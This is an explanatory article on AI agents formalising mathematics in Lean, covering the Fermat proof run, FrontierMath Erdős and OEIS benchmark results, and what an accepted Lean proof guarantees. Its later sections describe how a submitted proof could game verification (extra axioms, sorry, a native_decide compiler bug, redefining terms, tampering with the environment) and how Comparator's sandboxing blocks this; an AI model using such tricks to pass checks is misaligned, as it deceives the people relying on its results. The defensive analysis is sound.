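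The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* goes further, saying that only the platform changed between failure and success. Anthropic's account does not establish this. It does not say whether the failed attempts used the same model, and the successful run could reuse code from those attempts.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* gives a timeline of that run, which began on 7 August. The agents had proved about 2,100 theorems by the end of the second day and more than 10,000 by the sixth. They often greatly overestimated how long the work would take. On the morning of the fifth day, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of Mazur's argument, but they finished it at about 9:40 that evening. On the tenth day, a step that the plan had estimated would take weeks took two hours and sixteen minutes, mostly because the agent had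 already written a proof containing the hard part.

The agents proved the last open statement at 10 pm on 17 August. They had already proved the statements that depended on it, assuming their prerequisites, so the rest of the graph, including Ribet's theorem, the last part of Wiles's argument and Fermat's Last Theorem itself, was fully proved within seconds.

The final proof has 29,511 theorems in about 13 million lines, about 2.5 million of which are boilerplate. The run used about six billion output tokens, or roughly 200,000 per theorem. This average includes planning, reviews and abandoned attempts. Each theorem's file also contains about 18 smaller lemmas.

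The Next Web estimated that the Fermat run cost $300,000 by multiplying the six billion tokens by the list price of a comparable model, but this leaves out the text the agents read. In the textbook run, output accounted for about $14,000 of the estimated $100,000. With the same proportions, the Fermat run would have cost around $2 million at list prices, although Anthropic ran its own model and presumably paid less.

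People wrote no mathematics during the run and no Lean apart from the one-line statement of the theorem. Peng and others offered encouragement and set priorities, with messages such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority". But the agents drew on a great deal of earlier human work. They followed a 1995 exposition of Wiles's proof by Darmon, Diamond and Taylor, built on Mathlib, and adapted 106 files from two human-led formalisation projects. One of those projects had already proved the theorem for a class of exponents called regular primes. That result matters because Claude's main argument works only for p ≥ 17, according to a passage by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard quoted in a Hacker News comment.

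### Reviewing statements before proving them

Lean will not accept a proof of a false lemma, so a false statement could not have corrupted the final theorem. But it could have wasted days of work if agents had built a large part of the graph on it before anyone noticed. Other agents therefore usually checked that a statement was true as written before work on its proof began.

The checks were not always enough. On the last morning, one agent approved a lemma after arguing that it held in a particular case. Another agent computed that case and found a counterexample before anyone had tried to prove the lemma.

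A reviewer approved a second false lemma that same day. The lemma was, in effect, that if two maps f and g become equal after multiplication by r, they were equal to begin with. In general, one cannot cancel the multiplication this way. On a 12-hour clock, for example, doubling 3 and doubling 9 both give 6. Cancelling is valid in this setting if f and g respect addition, but the reviewer had overlooked that the lemma did not require this. About an hour and a half before the end of the run, another agent objected. The reviewer rechecked its argument, found the mistake and decided to post a correction. Less than three hours earlier, an agent writing a different statement had similarly cancelled a multiplication on the wrong side, but had noticed the mistake by itself.

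Claude chose most of the excerpts that Anthropic published, so they don't show how often a review missed something. But they suggest that an independent calculation is more useful than a second reading of the same argument.

### "Proved on prove2me"

Twenty-five minutes after the last statement was proved, a team member asked in the group's chat whether the whole theorem was now formalised. An agent replied that the platform had checked about 30,000 proofs one at a time, each against only the statements of its prerequisites, and that nobody had yet checked them together. Until someone did, it wrote, the honest description was "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check".

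The distinction mattered because a proof might have matched a slightly different statement from the one its neighbours used or relied on an extra axiom, or the graph might have contained a loop. The agent said that the recheck would recompile every file outside the platform and test for all three problems.

The team recompiled all 29,511 theorems the next morning. The agent had expected combining them into a single Lean project to take about another week, but the team did it the following day. The project fails to build if it contains a `sorry` or if the final theorem depends on any axiom beyond Lean's three standard ones. Comparator then confirmed that the statement was the intended one, and an independent version of the kernel also accepted the proof.

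The build also derives Mathlib's own statement of Fermat's Last Theorem from Claude's. Only Mathlib's statement has to be right, and it involves nothing more advanced than adding and multiplying whole numbers. If an agent had defined modular forms strangely in the middle of the proof, the final theorem would still be true. The combinatorics textbook lacks this safeguard because its 340 targets are about objects that the agents had to define.

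### A correct proof that is hard to reuse

About two weeks after the run, Claude compared its proof with human-written Lean and listed the faults that would keep it out of Mathlib. Many of them follow from how the agents divided the work. They proved each theorem in isolation, so they kept writing the same small lemmas. About two in five theorem statements in the proof files match one in another file word for word, and one basic lemma appears in over 300 files. Prove2Me's search covers the theorems on the platform, but most of this repetition is in the roughly 533,000 helper lemmas inside individual proofs.

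The named theorems are also narrower than their names suggest. "Mazur" and "Ribet" refer only to the special cases that the argument needs, and according to the project's documentation, none of the named theorems should be cited as a formalisation of the general theorem. The released proof has no comments because the team removed the agents' notes, which mixed mathematics with bookkeeping.

Maintaining the proof would take a lot of work and computing time. When the team moved it from Lean 4.30 to 4.33, with the matching version of Mathlib, 26% of the proof files changed and 19% needed individual repair. Many files also raise Lean's limit on computation, some to 2,000 times the default. A complete build takes almost six hours on a 96-core machine.

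Buzzard told Anthropic that the proof showed that AI formalisations are robust enough to build on. This was clearly true within the run, where each layer of theorems built on the previous one, but it is less clear whether others can build on the code in later versions of Lean.

### The project that Claude overtook

Buzzard leads a project at Imperial College London to formalise the same theorem. It is funded until September 2029, according to Imperial College London's *Fermat's Last Theorem*. In his April 2026 slides for the talk *What goes into Formalizing Fermat?* (Buzzard, 2026), he still presented automatic formalisation as something that might help later.

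His project currently aims to reduce the theorem to results that mathematicians knew by the late 1980s, rather than to prove it completely. It follows a more recent version of Wiles's argument, and people review every change. The Lean website lists other aims, including adding the objects of modern number theory to Mathlib and giving graduate students accessible projects, and a proof with 13 million uncommented lines does little to further either of these.

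In *FLT*, a post on his blog Xena, Buzzard congratulated Anthropic on formalising the last of a well-known list of 100 challenge theorems. He had compiled the code himself and looked for signs of cheating. The Next Web reports that he asked an agent to flag every line that was neither a definition nor a proof. It flagged about 100 lines, which defined a convenience tactic. He considered it extremely unlikely that the agents had exploited a bug in Lean.

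He also said that number theorists had learned nothing new about Fermat's Last Theorem. He had already put the odds that Wiles's proof was correct at 99.9%, and wrote that the formalisation "just faithfully follows the early literature on the proof and adds nothing". But he was impressed that agents had formalised thousands of pages of that literature in eleven days, so he expects them to start formalising new research as it appears.

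The agents also took the upper part of their graph from the literature. Darmon, Diamond and Taylor set out which large theorems the proof needs and how they fit together, whereas nobody can draw that part in advance for an open problem. The later, even longer Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis did establish a new theorem.

Mathlib still depends on human reviewers because its maintainers, including Buzzard, do not accept reviews by AI. They are also reluctant to review AI-written code, and about 3,000 proposed changes are already open. Buzzard's grant still commits him to contributing the foundations of the subject to the library and to writing a document in which people can explore the modern proof. He doubts that Anthropic will write such a document.

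## Success rates and costs on fixed sets of open problems

Most of the results described so far were made public because they were successes. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, an essay based on his International Congress of Mathematicians lecture, Tao (2026) objects that most such evidence has not "been gathered under controlled scientific conditions". Companies announce successes but not failures, so nobody can work out a success rate. They often omit the number of attempts and the computing cost. Outsiders cannot tell how much a mathematician guided the model, or how much of the solution was already in the literature it was trained on.

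OpenAI's ten results from August 2026, which the company called a "selection", illustrate the problem of unreported failures. In *1st August 2026*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) took the company's figure of about $2,000 to be the cost of each solution, not of all ten. He pointed out that there was no information about how many other problems had cost as much without being solved. Another problem is that published solutions can be mistaken for new ones. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, an OpenAI vice-president posted in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. The model had found solutions already published by others, and he deleted the post.

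Adamczewski and Bloom add a fifth objection, that nobody systematically tries different models on the same problems. Their benchmark, FrontierMath Erdős, is a fixed list of 68 open conjectures. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures progress in AI, released it on 1 September 2026. Every model gets the same problems, software and budget, with no human help, and Epoch AI reports failures as well as successes.

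These rules cannot keep a model from relying on prior literature, but the choice of open problems partly limits this, because they have no complete published solution to copy. A model may still solve one by combining known methods in a way nobody had tried. Adamczewski and Bloom count some work of this kind as real research, and they expect experts to need time to judge how new any given solution is.

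### Choosing the conjectures

Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs erdosproblems.com, which listed 1,217 problems at the time, 652 of them open. He had criticised people for using his site to measure AI. The problems vary enormously in difficulty, and many of those that AI solved were obscure questions that needed only small changes to well-known techniques. He makes an exception for a few, including the unit-distance conjecture, which mathematicians had worked on for decades.

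For the benchmark, Bloom chose the open problems that seemed to him the most difficult and interesting. A human solution to any of them had to be worth a paper in a high-level journal. One is the Erdős–Straus conjecture, which says that for every whole number n greater than 2, 4/n is the sum of three different fractions of the form 1/x, where x is a positive whole number. Bloom roughly estimates that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this standard before September.

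Bloom describes the selection as very personal. Seven of the problems concern Sidon sets, which are sets of whole numbers whose pairwise sums are all different, so a single new idea might settle several at once. Three others are conjectures about the Hadwiger–Nelson problem, which asks how many colours it takes to paint the plane so that no two points at distance 1 have the same colour. Mathematicians know that the answer is 5, 6 or 7, and the benchmark has one conjecture for each value.

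An agent has to prove either the conjecture or its negation in Lean. Fifty of the 68 Lean statements come from *Formal Conjectures* (2026), the public collection that AlphaProof Nexus also used. AI wrote the other 18, and Bloom reviewed them. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) warns that Epoch AI's staff are not Lean experts and that some statements may contain errors.

### One attempt, $300 and 72 hours

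The agent is a terminal agent of the kind described earlier, with a shell, a text editor and a tool that shows how much time and money is left. It can start subagents and keep notes and a task list. Its computer has Lean with Mathlib, SageMath, Python and a copy of 476,000 mathematics preprints dated up to 2022. It has no network connection, so the agent cannot search for a solution online. Each model gets one attempt per conjecture and must stop after spending $300 or working for 72 hours. Comparator then checks the submitted proof on a separate system that the agent cannot reach.

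Epoch AI tested five models. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures, or 3%. It disproved problem 74 in 15 hours for $218 and proved problem 126 in 16 hours for $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none.

GPT-6 Astra also disproved problem 1 in that run, but the disproof does not count towards its score because it cost $405, which is over the $300 limit. OpenAI had not yet published prices for the model, so the harness calculated its costs at the rates for GPT-5.6 Sol. The real prices were about twice as high, and attempts that had stopped at an apparent $300 had cost between $545 and $572. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated the cost of every attempt and kept only the resolutions that had cost $300 or less.

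The correction is fair to the other models, since an attempt that failed with $550 would also have failed with $300. But GPT-6 Astra could see its budget while it worked. When it had actually spent $300, the tool showed about $160 spent and $140 left, and the model might have planned differently if the tool had shown the true figure.

Problem 1, which dates from 1931, was probably the oldest open Erdős problem. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different sum. The sets {1, 2, 4, 8} and {3, 5, 6, 7} both have this property, and the second has a smaller largest number. A set of n numbers has 2ⁿ selections, and Erdős conjectured that its largest number must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The best earlier construction had brought the fraction down to about 0.22. GPT-6 Astra disproved the conjecture by proving that the fraction can be as small as one likes,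 although its proof does not show how many numbers this takes.

### The disproof of problem 74

Problem 74 is about colouring graphs, which are sets of points with edges joining some of them. No edge may join two points of the same colour. Two colours are enough exactly when the graph has no closed route with an odd number of edges. A pentagon therefore needs three colours, but only two if any one edge is removed.

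In 1982, Erdős, Hajnal and Szemerédi wrote about infinite graphs in which any n points, with the edges between them, can be made two-colourable by removing at most f(n) edges, where f is a function that grows without limit, however slowly. They suspected that for every such f, some graph of this kind needs infinitely many colours.

GPT-6 Astra proved this false. If f grows slowly enough, three colours are always sufficient. The formal proof shows only that some such f exists, but Adamczewski and Bloom say the argument seems to work when f(n) is about log n/log log n. Ignoring constant factors, that is about 5 when n is a million.

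The proof first reduces the problem to finite graphs, since three colours are enough for an infinite graph if they are enough for every finite piece of it. It removes a few edges to destroy the shortest odd loops, then a few more to destroy slightly longer ones, and continues until no odd loops are left and two colours are enough. The proof then puts the edges back in reverse order, one batch at a time. If a restored edge joins two points of the same colour, the proof resolves the conflict by recolouring some points with the third colour. It controls where that colour appears so that the same repair works for the next batch. Since each batch is small, this continues until all the edges are back.

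Epoch AI describes the result as a counterexample, and it is one in the sense that it supplies a function f for which the conjecture fails. A short program can check the Jacobian map but not this result, because the claim here covers every graph that satisfies the condition.

### Repeated attempts

Epoch AI also ran GPT-6 Astra on the same conjectures outside the benchmark's rules, with larger budgets and some changes to the agent. Across these runs and the original one, the model resolved five of the 68 conjectures at least once.

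| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405, $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The score of two looks fairly stable, because every success on problems 74 and 126 cost less than $300 and every success on the other three cost more. Still, the most expensive disproof of problem 74 cost almost six times as much as the cheapest. On a first reading, Adamczewski and Bloom found three distinct arguments among the six disproofs of problem 74 and three among the four proofs of problem 126.

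Epoch AI made 172 attempts on 56 of the other conjectures, between two and five on each, and none succeeded. The model may still be able to solve some of the 56, because a conjecture that it can solve one time in three has about a 30% chance of going unsolved in three independent attempts.

The two successful attempts in the benchmark run cost $233 on average, but including the other 66 attempts at $300 each brings the total to $20,265, or about $10,100 per resolution. Adamczewski and Bloom also arrive at roughly $10,000, which they say may be considered modest for an important open problem. At the prices actually in effect, the run must have cost between $36,000 and $38,000. Counting problem 1, it produced three resolutions, at $12,000 to $13,000 each.

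All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, or over $44,000 for each of the five conjectures. This figure overstates the cost of finding five solutions and stopping, because some of the money was spent solving problems 74 and 126 again. It is still far above the $47 to $1,384 that the successful attempts cost.

### Solutions from outside the benchmark

Other solutions soon followed. The benchmark page for Adamczewski and Bloom's paper, last updated on 29 October, lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved and attributes many of the solutions to a single release by OpenAI. According to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), that release, on 6 October, contained 722 papers addressing 372 open problems, and some mathematicians call it the "Mathpocalypse". Liu cites a Retraction Watch article, published two days after the release, which reported that OpenAI was withdrawing preprints from it.

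The counts of 722 and 372 leave out failures, so neither is a success rate. But Bloom fixed his list before the release, so it provides a denominator. A quarter of the problems he considered the most difficult and interesting had solutions within two months. This is not comparable with GPT-6 Astra's 3%, because the outside solutions were not limited to one $300 attempt, and they do not count towards any model's score on the page.

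Published solutions will eventually make the benchmark less useful, because later models may learn them in training. This had not happened by the end of October. No model Epoch AI had tested had a published training cutoff later than June 2026, when all 68 problems were still unsolved. When testing newer models, Epoch AI can leave out problems solved before each model's cutoff.

### OEIS Open

Less famous problems are much cheaper to solve. Adamczewski's *OEIS Open* uses the 492 conjectures about integer sequences on which Tsoukalas and colleagues tested AlphaProof Nexus. Its basic agent is a simple loop with a shell, a text editor and the budget tool. Each model had one attempt at each conjecture, with a $50 limit.

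| Model | Conjectures resolved | Average cost of a success | Approximate cost per resolution, with failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30% (147) | $10 | $130 |
| GPT-5.5 | 26% | $6 | $150 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 22% | $9 | $190 |

The last column assumes that every failed attempt used its full $50, which Adamczewski says was typical. It is more than ten times the average cost of a success, but a small fraction of the $10,000 on FrontierMath Erdős.

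One of the conjectures, proposed by Zhi-Wei Sun in 2013, concerns the numbers 2ᵏ − k. For k = 1, 2, 3 and 4, they leave remainders of 1, 2, 2 and 0 when divided by 3, so the first four numbers are enough to produce every possible remainder. Sun conjectured that, when dividing by n, the count needed is always less than 2(p − 1), where p is the nth prime. For n = 3, this bound is 8. An agent found that the conjecture fails at n = 550,172, where at least 17,135,927 numbers are needed and the bound is at most 17,135,926. The agent also had to prove in Lean that its calculations were correct. The attempt cost $56, so it came from a second set of runs with a higher spending limit.

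In those runs, each model could spend up to $200 on each of 100 randomly chosen conjectures. Claude Fable 5 resolved 44 and GPT-5.6 Sol 43, only a few more than the previous generation of models. Across the runs, a tenfold increase in spending added about ten percentage points to the score, and the gains showed no clear sign of levelling off.

Adamczewski also gave some of the models a more elaborate agent, with subagents, lasting notes and a task list, or the library of 476,000 preprints. Neither improved the scores. FrontierMath Erdős includes both anyway, in case later models can use them better. With only 100 conjectures, the scores have a standard error of about five points, so a small benefit could have gone unnoticed. The library may also have contained little relevant to these questions. For 47% of the full set, the encyclopedia's entry on the sequence lists no links or references.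 The result is therefore weak evidence about problems with a long history of partial results.

The basic agent's results also bear on whether elaborate scaffolding is worthwhile. With Claude Opus 4.8, it resolved more than three times as many conjectures as AlphaProof Nexus, which resolved 44, at a similar cost per success. But Opus 4.8 came out three months after the model in AlphaProof Nexus, so the comparison does not separate the effect of a simpler harness from that of a newer model.

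Most of these conjectures have probably received little attention. Gemini chose them with instructions to avoid famous problems, and Sun alone proposed 37% of them. Nobody has reviewed the whole set for mistakes in the Lean statements, and a wrong statement is often easier to prove or disprove than the intended one.

### Theorems that already have proofs

Current systems do far better on theorems that people have already proved. ProofBench consists of theorems at graduate or advanced-undergraduate level. According to Epoch AI, a model has up to 40 turns to prove each one in Lean, and can search Mathlib and run code. In Vals AI's *ProofBench* rankings, Claude Fable 5.1 proved all 100 theorems at an average cost of $2.70. The same model resolved none of the 68 Erdős conjectures, although it had more than a hundred times as much money for each one.

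LeanEval is a harder, public collection of theorems that can mostly be stated with Mathlib's existing definitions but are difficult to prove in Lean. Anyone can submit solutions. According to the introduction to lean-eval's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard*, the problems should usually not be open, and should preferably have a published proof. The organisers hoped that most would be too hard for the models publicly available at launch. In an early version of the lean-eval rankings, ByteDance's Seed Prover led with 45 problems solved. By late November 2026, Axiom Prover had 264 in the rankings and a team called Humanfia had 262. The organisers add new problems over time, so the increase is not all due to better systems.

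Both leaders have formalised Wang and Zahl's theorem that a set in three-dimensional space containing a unit line segment in every direction must have dimension 3. This was a famous open problem until recently. Humanfia's proof of another theorem, about the symmetries of three-dimensional spaces, consists of 5,271 Lean files and takes almost three hours to check on four processors.

The rankings do not compare models under equal conditions. Teams choose their own software and budgets, and the list does not show how often they failed. The label on Humanfia's entry mentions GPT-5.6 Sol, but the team says it produced these two proofs with newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. For the first proof, people also prepared notes on the proof strategy and supplied the relevant papers. Harmonic's Aristotle is at a disadvantage because the organiser usually excluded problems that it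 could solve in a single query.

### What a count of solved problems leaves out

An agent can find a correct proof and still fail FrontierMath Erdős because it cannot finish formalising the proof in Lean. The disproof of the unit-distance conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary language, but Epoch AI reports that a later formalisation took 1.2 million lines, mostly to supply theory missing from Mathlib. Nobody could expect an agent to write that much for $300. The scores may therefore substantially understate the models' mathematical ability.

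The requirement also favours proofs that need little background. The solutions to problems 74 and 126 use elementary methods, and so does the proof of problem 548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture from 1962. Under this conjecture, a graph with n points and more than (k − 2)n/2 edges contains every tree with k points, where a tree is a connected graph without cycles. The proof counts the edges that meet the first point in each ordering of the n points, and adds these counts over all orderings. If the graph has m edges, the total is 2m(n − 1)!. By induction, the total is at most (k − 2)n! if the graph does not contain some tree with k points. Dividing by 2(n − 1)! then gives m ≤ (k − 2)n/2.

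Neither benchmark gives credit for partial progress, such as a proof that one of its conjectures implies a famous open problem like the Collatz conjecture. Mathematicians would value such a proof because it would explain why nobody had been able to settle the conjecture in the benchmark.

The tests also don't require a model to find a good question. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who often finds it much harder to work out what the key lemmas should say than to prove them. Mathematicians disagree about whether AI will learn to do such work, and tests on existing conjectures cannot settle the matter. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, expects AI to produce new conjectures and insightful definitions within a few years. The essay itself, which is by a mathematician, argues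 that predictions that mathematicians will become obsolete rest on a mistaken belief that their main purpose is to prove theorems. *Calabi-Yau at 50* reports that some of its author's colleagues think AI can never be creative enough to open up new fields.

Tao considers building theories at least as important as solving problems. He argues that the number of solved problems used to be a reasonable measure of progress because work on a hard problem also tended to produce techniques, trained students and textbooks. Companies that aim directly at the number may get solutions without these other benefits. He divides problem-solving into five stages. FrontierMath Erdős measures the first two, finding a proof and verifying it. The other three are explaining the proof, getting other mathematicians to absorb and accept it, and working it into the standard theory of the subject.

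The later stages depend on experts' time, which is in growing demand. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25% of new mathematics preprints in August 2026 acknowledged using AI, up from 4% in April. Bloom has written informal explanations of GPT-6 Astra's five solutions, which he regards as placeholders until experts publish full papers. Problem 571 concerns how many edges a graph can have before it must contain a given smaller graph, and Bloom considers its proof the most difficult of the five. Lean has accepted the proof, but it is not yet clear how it relates to the large body of earlier work on the problem.

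## What an accepted Lean proof guarantees

Lean can accept a proof that doesn't settle the problem it was written for, so an accepted proof needs further checks before anyone relies on it. Lean's kernel checks that the proof follows from the axioms. Comparator, the tool that decides whether a submission to FrontierMath Erdős counts, checks that it proves the statement that was set. People have to judge whether that statement means what the mathematician had in mind, since a program can only compare one formal statement with another.

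### The axiom list

Lean has three standard axioms, which most mathematicians take for granted. Under `propext`, two propositions are equal if each implies the other. `Quot.sound` lets users treat different objects as the same when a chosen relation links them, like 1 and 13 on a clock. `Classical.choice` picks an element from any nonempty collection, and Lean uses it to derive the usual form of proof by contradiction.

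A Lean file can declare further axioms, however. This one compiles without a warning:

```
import Mathlib
axiom helper : FermatLastTheorem
theorem flt : FermatLastTheorem := helper
```

The kernel accepts the proof because the theorem follows from the axiom. A `sorry` works similarly, since Lean fills the gap with an axiom called `sorryAx`. In the editor, two blue ticks appear beside a finished theorem, but the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that they appear even if a lemma the theorem relies on contains a `sorry`. The command `#print axioms flt` exposes both problems by listing every axiom the theorem depends on, including those its lemmas use.

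An extra axiom can also come from the tactic `native_decide`, which runs a calculation as compiled code and records the result as an axiom. The kernel calculates by unfolding definitions, which is slow, so the tactic is convenient when a proof has thousands of cases to check. But the proof then depends on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel.

Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes an example of this danger. In September 2026, the security company found that one of Lean's functions for extracting part of a text gave two different results for the same input. A piece taken from far beyond the end of the text was empty according to the function's logical definition, but the compiled code returned the whole text. Anything can be proved from this contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem. The blue ticks appeared as usual. The kernel had received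 the compiled result as an axiom, so it had not made an error. This was visible in the axiom list, which contained a fourth entry, added by `native_decide`, besides the three standard axioms.

The bug affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. Lean's developers merged a first fix about three hours after the report and removed the remaining mismatch five days later. Claude's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem uses only the three standard axioms, so it does not rely on compiled results.

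### What Comparator requires

Reading the axiom list is enough if the proof's author is honest. But compiling a Lean file can run arbitrary code, which might alter other files or add theorems without kernel checking. The Lean Language Reference therefore distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, and it classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. This is a precaution rather than a finding about how agents behave. Still, an agent that tries hundreds of ways to get a file accepted could happen to find one that exploits a weakness.

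Comparator works with two files. The challenge contains the theorem with a placeholder for its proof, and the person setting the problem writes it. The solution contains the same theorem with a real proof. Adamczewski and Bloom list the attacks that their setup is meant to stop:

| Requirement | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| The theorem has exactly the same statement in both files | Proving something that only resembles the conjecture |
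| Every definition behind the statement is also the same | Redefining a term so that the conjecture becomes trivial |
| The proof uses only permitted axioms, normally the standard three | Assuming the result, leaving a gap or trusting compiled code |
| The kernel checks the whole solution again from scratch | Switching off the kernel, or slipping theorems past it |
| The check runs outside the agent's own environment | Tampering with Mathlib, Lean or the challenge file |

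The rule about definitions matters because changing a definition can make a theorem trivial. One conjecture in the benchmark says that every convex polygon has a corner with no four other corners at the same distance from it. If a submission could redefine "convex polygon" so that no shape qualified, the claim would be automatically true, even though the line stating the theorem hadn't changed.

Adamczewski and Bloom satisfy the last requirement with two isolated containers. The agent has full shell access in one and could rewrite its copy of Mathlib there, but this would not affect the check, because only the text of its submission goes to the other container, which has a clean copy of Lean. Comparator compiles the text there in a sandbox, a process with very limited permission to write files, and reaches its verdict outside the sandbox. A separate program first exports the proof to another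 format so that Comparator does not have to load the compiled files, which the tool's documentation, Lean's *Comparator*, treats as a possible route for a sophisticated attack.

The person running Comparator must also be able to trust everything the challenge file imports, and must not have compiled the solution on the same machine beforehand, since compiling it could have changed the challenge. The sandbox has to work as well.

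Comparator can guarantee much less when a problem asks for an answer as well as a proof. The challenge then contains a blank definition for the solver to fill in. In an example from Lean's documentation, the solver has to supply a statement and prove it equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. The setter wants either "true" or "false", but a solver can fill the blank with the Riemann hypothesis itself. The proof then takes one line, because every statement is equivalent to itself, and the submission passes all of Comparator's tests. The documentation therefore says that a person or another program must always check what the solver filled in.

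FrontierMath Erdős has no blanks, which is why it splits the Hadwiger–Nelson problem into three yes-or-no conjectures.

### A second kernel

All of these checks assume that the kernel has no bug that would make it accept a false proof. Comparator can reduce this risk by also running nanoda, a kernel developed independently in Rust. A false proof would then have to get past both kernels. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that Lean has had bugs, like any software, but that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be present in another.

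A second kernel would not help if the logic that both kernels implement were inconsistent, or if both groups of programmers had misread the same rule in the same way. It also cannot detect that the formal statement differs from the intended theorem, because two correct kernels will both accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

The November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis was checked unusually thoroughly because, at 17 million lines, it was too long for anyone to read. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, kept a public log. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that all 175,187 files compiled and that the five central theorems depended only on the three standard axioms. A rebuild on a machine with no network connection exactly reproduced the 61.5-billion-byte exported proof. Two independent checkers, Nanoda and con-leche, accepted the proof. Techno-Science's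 *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors.

Sutherland also checked whether the Lean statement correctly expressed the Riemann hypothesis. According to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), he confirmed that the theorem used Mathlib's definition of the hypothesis, then used the proof to derive other statements known to be equivalent to it. A subtle mistake in the definition would probably have made one of these derivations fail. The definition was also in Mathlib before the proof existed, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof. Few open problems have a formal statement that people have examined this closely.

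### A misstated conjecture

A whole number is perfect if its divisors, including the number itself, add up to twice the number. For example, 6 is perfect because 1 + 2 + 3 + 6 = 12. Whether an odd perfect number exists is one of the oldest questions in mathematics. To say in Lean that there are none, one might require the difference between the sum and 2n to be zero:

```
import Mathlib
theorem no_odd_perfect :
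    ¬ ∃ n : ℕ, Odd n ∧ (∑ d ∈ n.divisors, d) - 2 * n = 0 := by
  sorry
```

This looks right, and on paper it would be. But n is a natural number here, so the subtraction stops at zero, as it did in the odd-square proof. The divisors of 3 add up to 4, and 4 − 6 is 0, so the number 3 passes for perfect. An agent can refute the conjecture almost immediately:

```
theorem refuted :
    ∃ n : ℕ, Odd n ∧ (∑ d ∈ n.divisors, d) - 2 * n = 0 :=
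  ⟨3, by decide⟩
```

The proof is valid and proves the statement in the file, but it establishes nothing about odd perfect numbers. Writing the condition without subtraction, as `(∑ d ∈ n.divisors, d) = 2 * n`, fixes the statement.

Other conventions can cause similar trouble. In Lean, 1/0 is 0, and for natural numbers 7/2 is 3. A mistake can also make a conjecture far too easy to prove. If its hypotheses contradict one another, any conclusion follows.

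Checking small cases reveals many of these errors. The faulty condition, for example, holds for 78 of the numbers from 1 to 100, although only 6 and 28 are perfect. AlphaProof Nexus's check of the first few terms of each integer sequence was one such test, which could catch a wrong sequence but not a mistake in the conjecture's claim about it. A suspiciously short proof is also a warning sign. Tsoukalas and colleagues report that their system's searches exposed several incorrect formal statements.

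Errors like this make up a larger share of the results than of the statements, because agents solve misstated problems more easily than correctly stated ones. Suppose, using invented figures, that 50 out of 1,000 formal statements are wrong, and that an agent resolves 45 of those 50 and 50 of the other 950. Only 5% of the statements are wrong, but they account for nearly half of the 95 results. Checking a random sample of the statements beforehand would therefore make the results look far more reliable than they are, so someone has to check the statements that the agent resolved.

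Adamczewski gave much the same advice in *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures*, a message to the encyclopedia's contributors. His experiments had settled 160 of the 492 conjectures, but he had taken the Lean statements from Tsoukalas and colleagues as they were. He wrote that most were "probably OK, but please check first!"

### Nine statements, seven problems

Even when the Lean is correct, the statements an agent resolves may not match the problems people say it has solved. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems* described the system's nine Erdős results as nine solved problems. The results were formal statements, and some problems had more than one. By Bloom's count, the nine statements came from seven problems, four of which the system had unambiguously resolved.

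| Erdős problem | What the agent settled | Status at Bloom's count |
|---|---|---|
| 125, 152 and 846 | The problem itself | Resolved |
| 26 | A weaker variant, which it disproved | Resolved |
| 741 | Two of three readings of the question | Marked as solved, with a caveat |
| 12 | Two of three parts | Open |
| 138 | A variant that Erdős also posed | Open |

Solving a variant of a problem can give a stronger result than solving the original. On problem 26, the agent disproved a weaker claim than the one people had asked about, which disproves the original claim too.

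Problem 741 is harder to classify because the original wording was ambiguous. It concerns the "density" of a set of whole numbers, roughly the fraction of all whole numbers that belong to the set. As one counts further, this fraction may approach a limit or keep rising and falling, so "density" could mean the limit, the highest level the fraction keeps returning to, or the lowest. The agent disproved the version about the limit and proved the one about the highest level. The one about the lowest level was still open. Each Lean statement was a fair reading of the wording, so whether the problem is solved depends on which version Erdős meant.

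Problem 138 reappeared in FrontierMath Erdős. When a problem in that benchmark contained several questions, Bloom chose the one he thought best captured the problem's spirit, usually the hardest. For Problem 138, he chose a question that AlphaProof Nexus had not addressed.

### How often agents misstate a textbook

Any of the hundreds of statements in a formalised textbook can go wrong in this way. In *Formalizing Numerical Analysis*, Meek, Ge and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often this happens. They had Claude Opus 4.6 agents formalise a textbook by J. C. Butcher on the numerical solution of differential equations, a subject that Mathlib barely covers. The agents fully formalised 84 of the book's 175 statements and left gaps in the proofs of 12 more.

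Meek and colleagues then compared only the Lean statements, not the proofs, with the book. They used a DeepSeek language model to check whether the Lean statement and the book's statement in each pair implied each other. A Lean statement could be stronger than the book's and still pass, but it failed if it did not imply the book's claim. They also ran the audit on two earlier projects, Gloeckle and colleagues' combinatorics textbook and M2F, a system that had formalised books on analysis.

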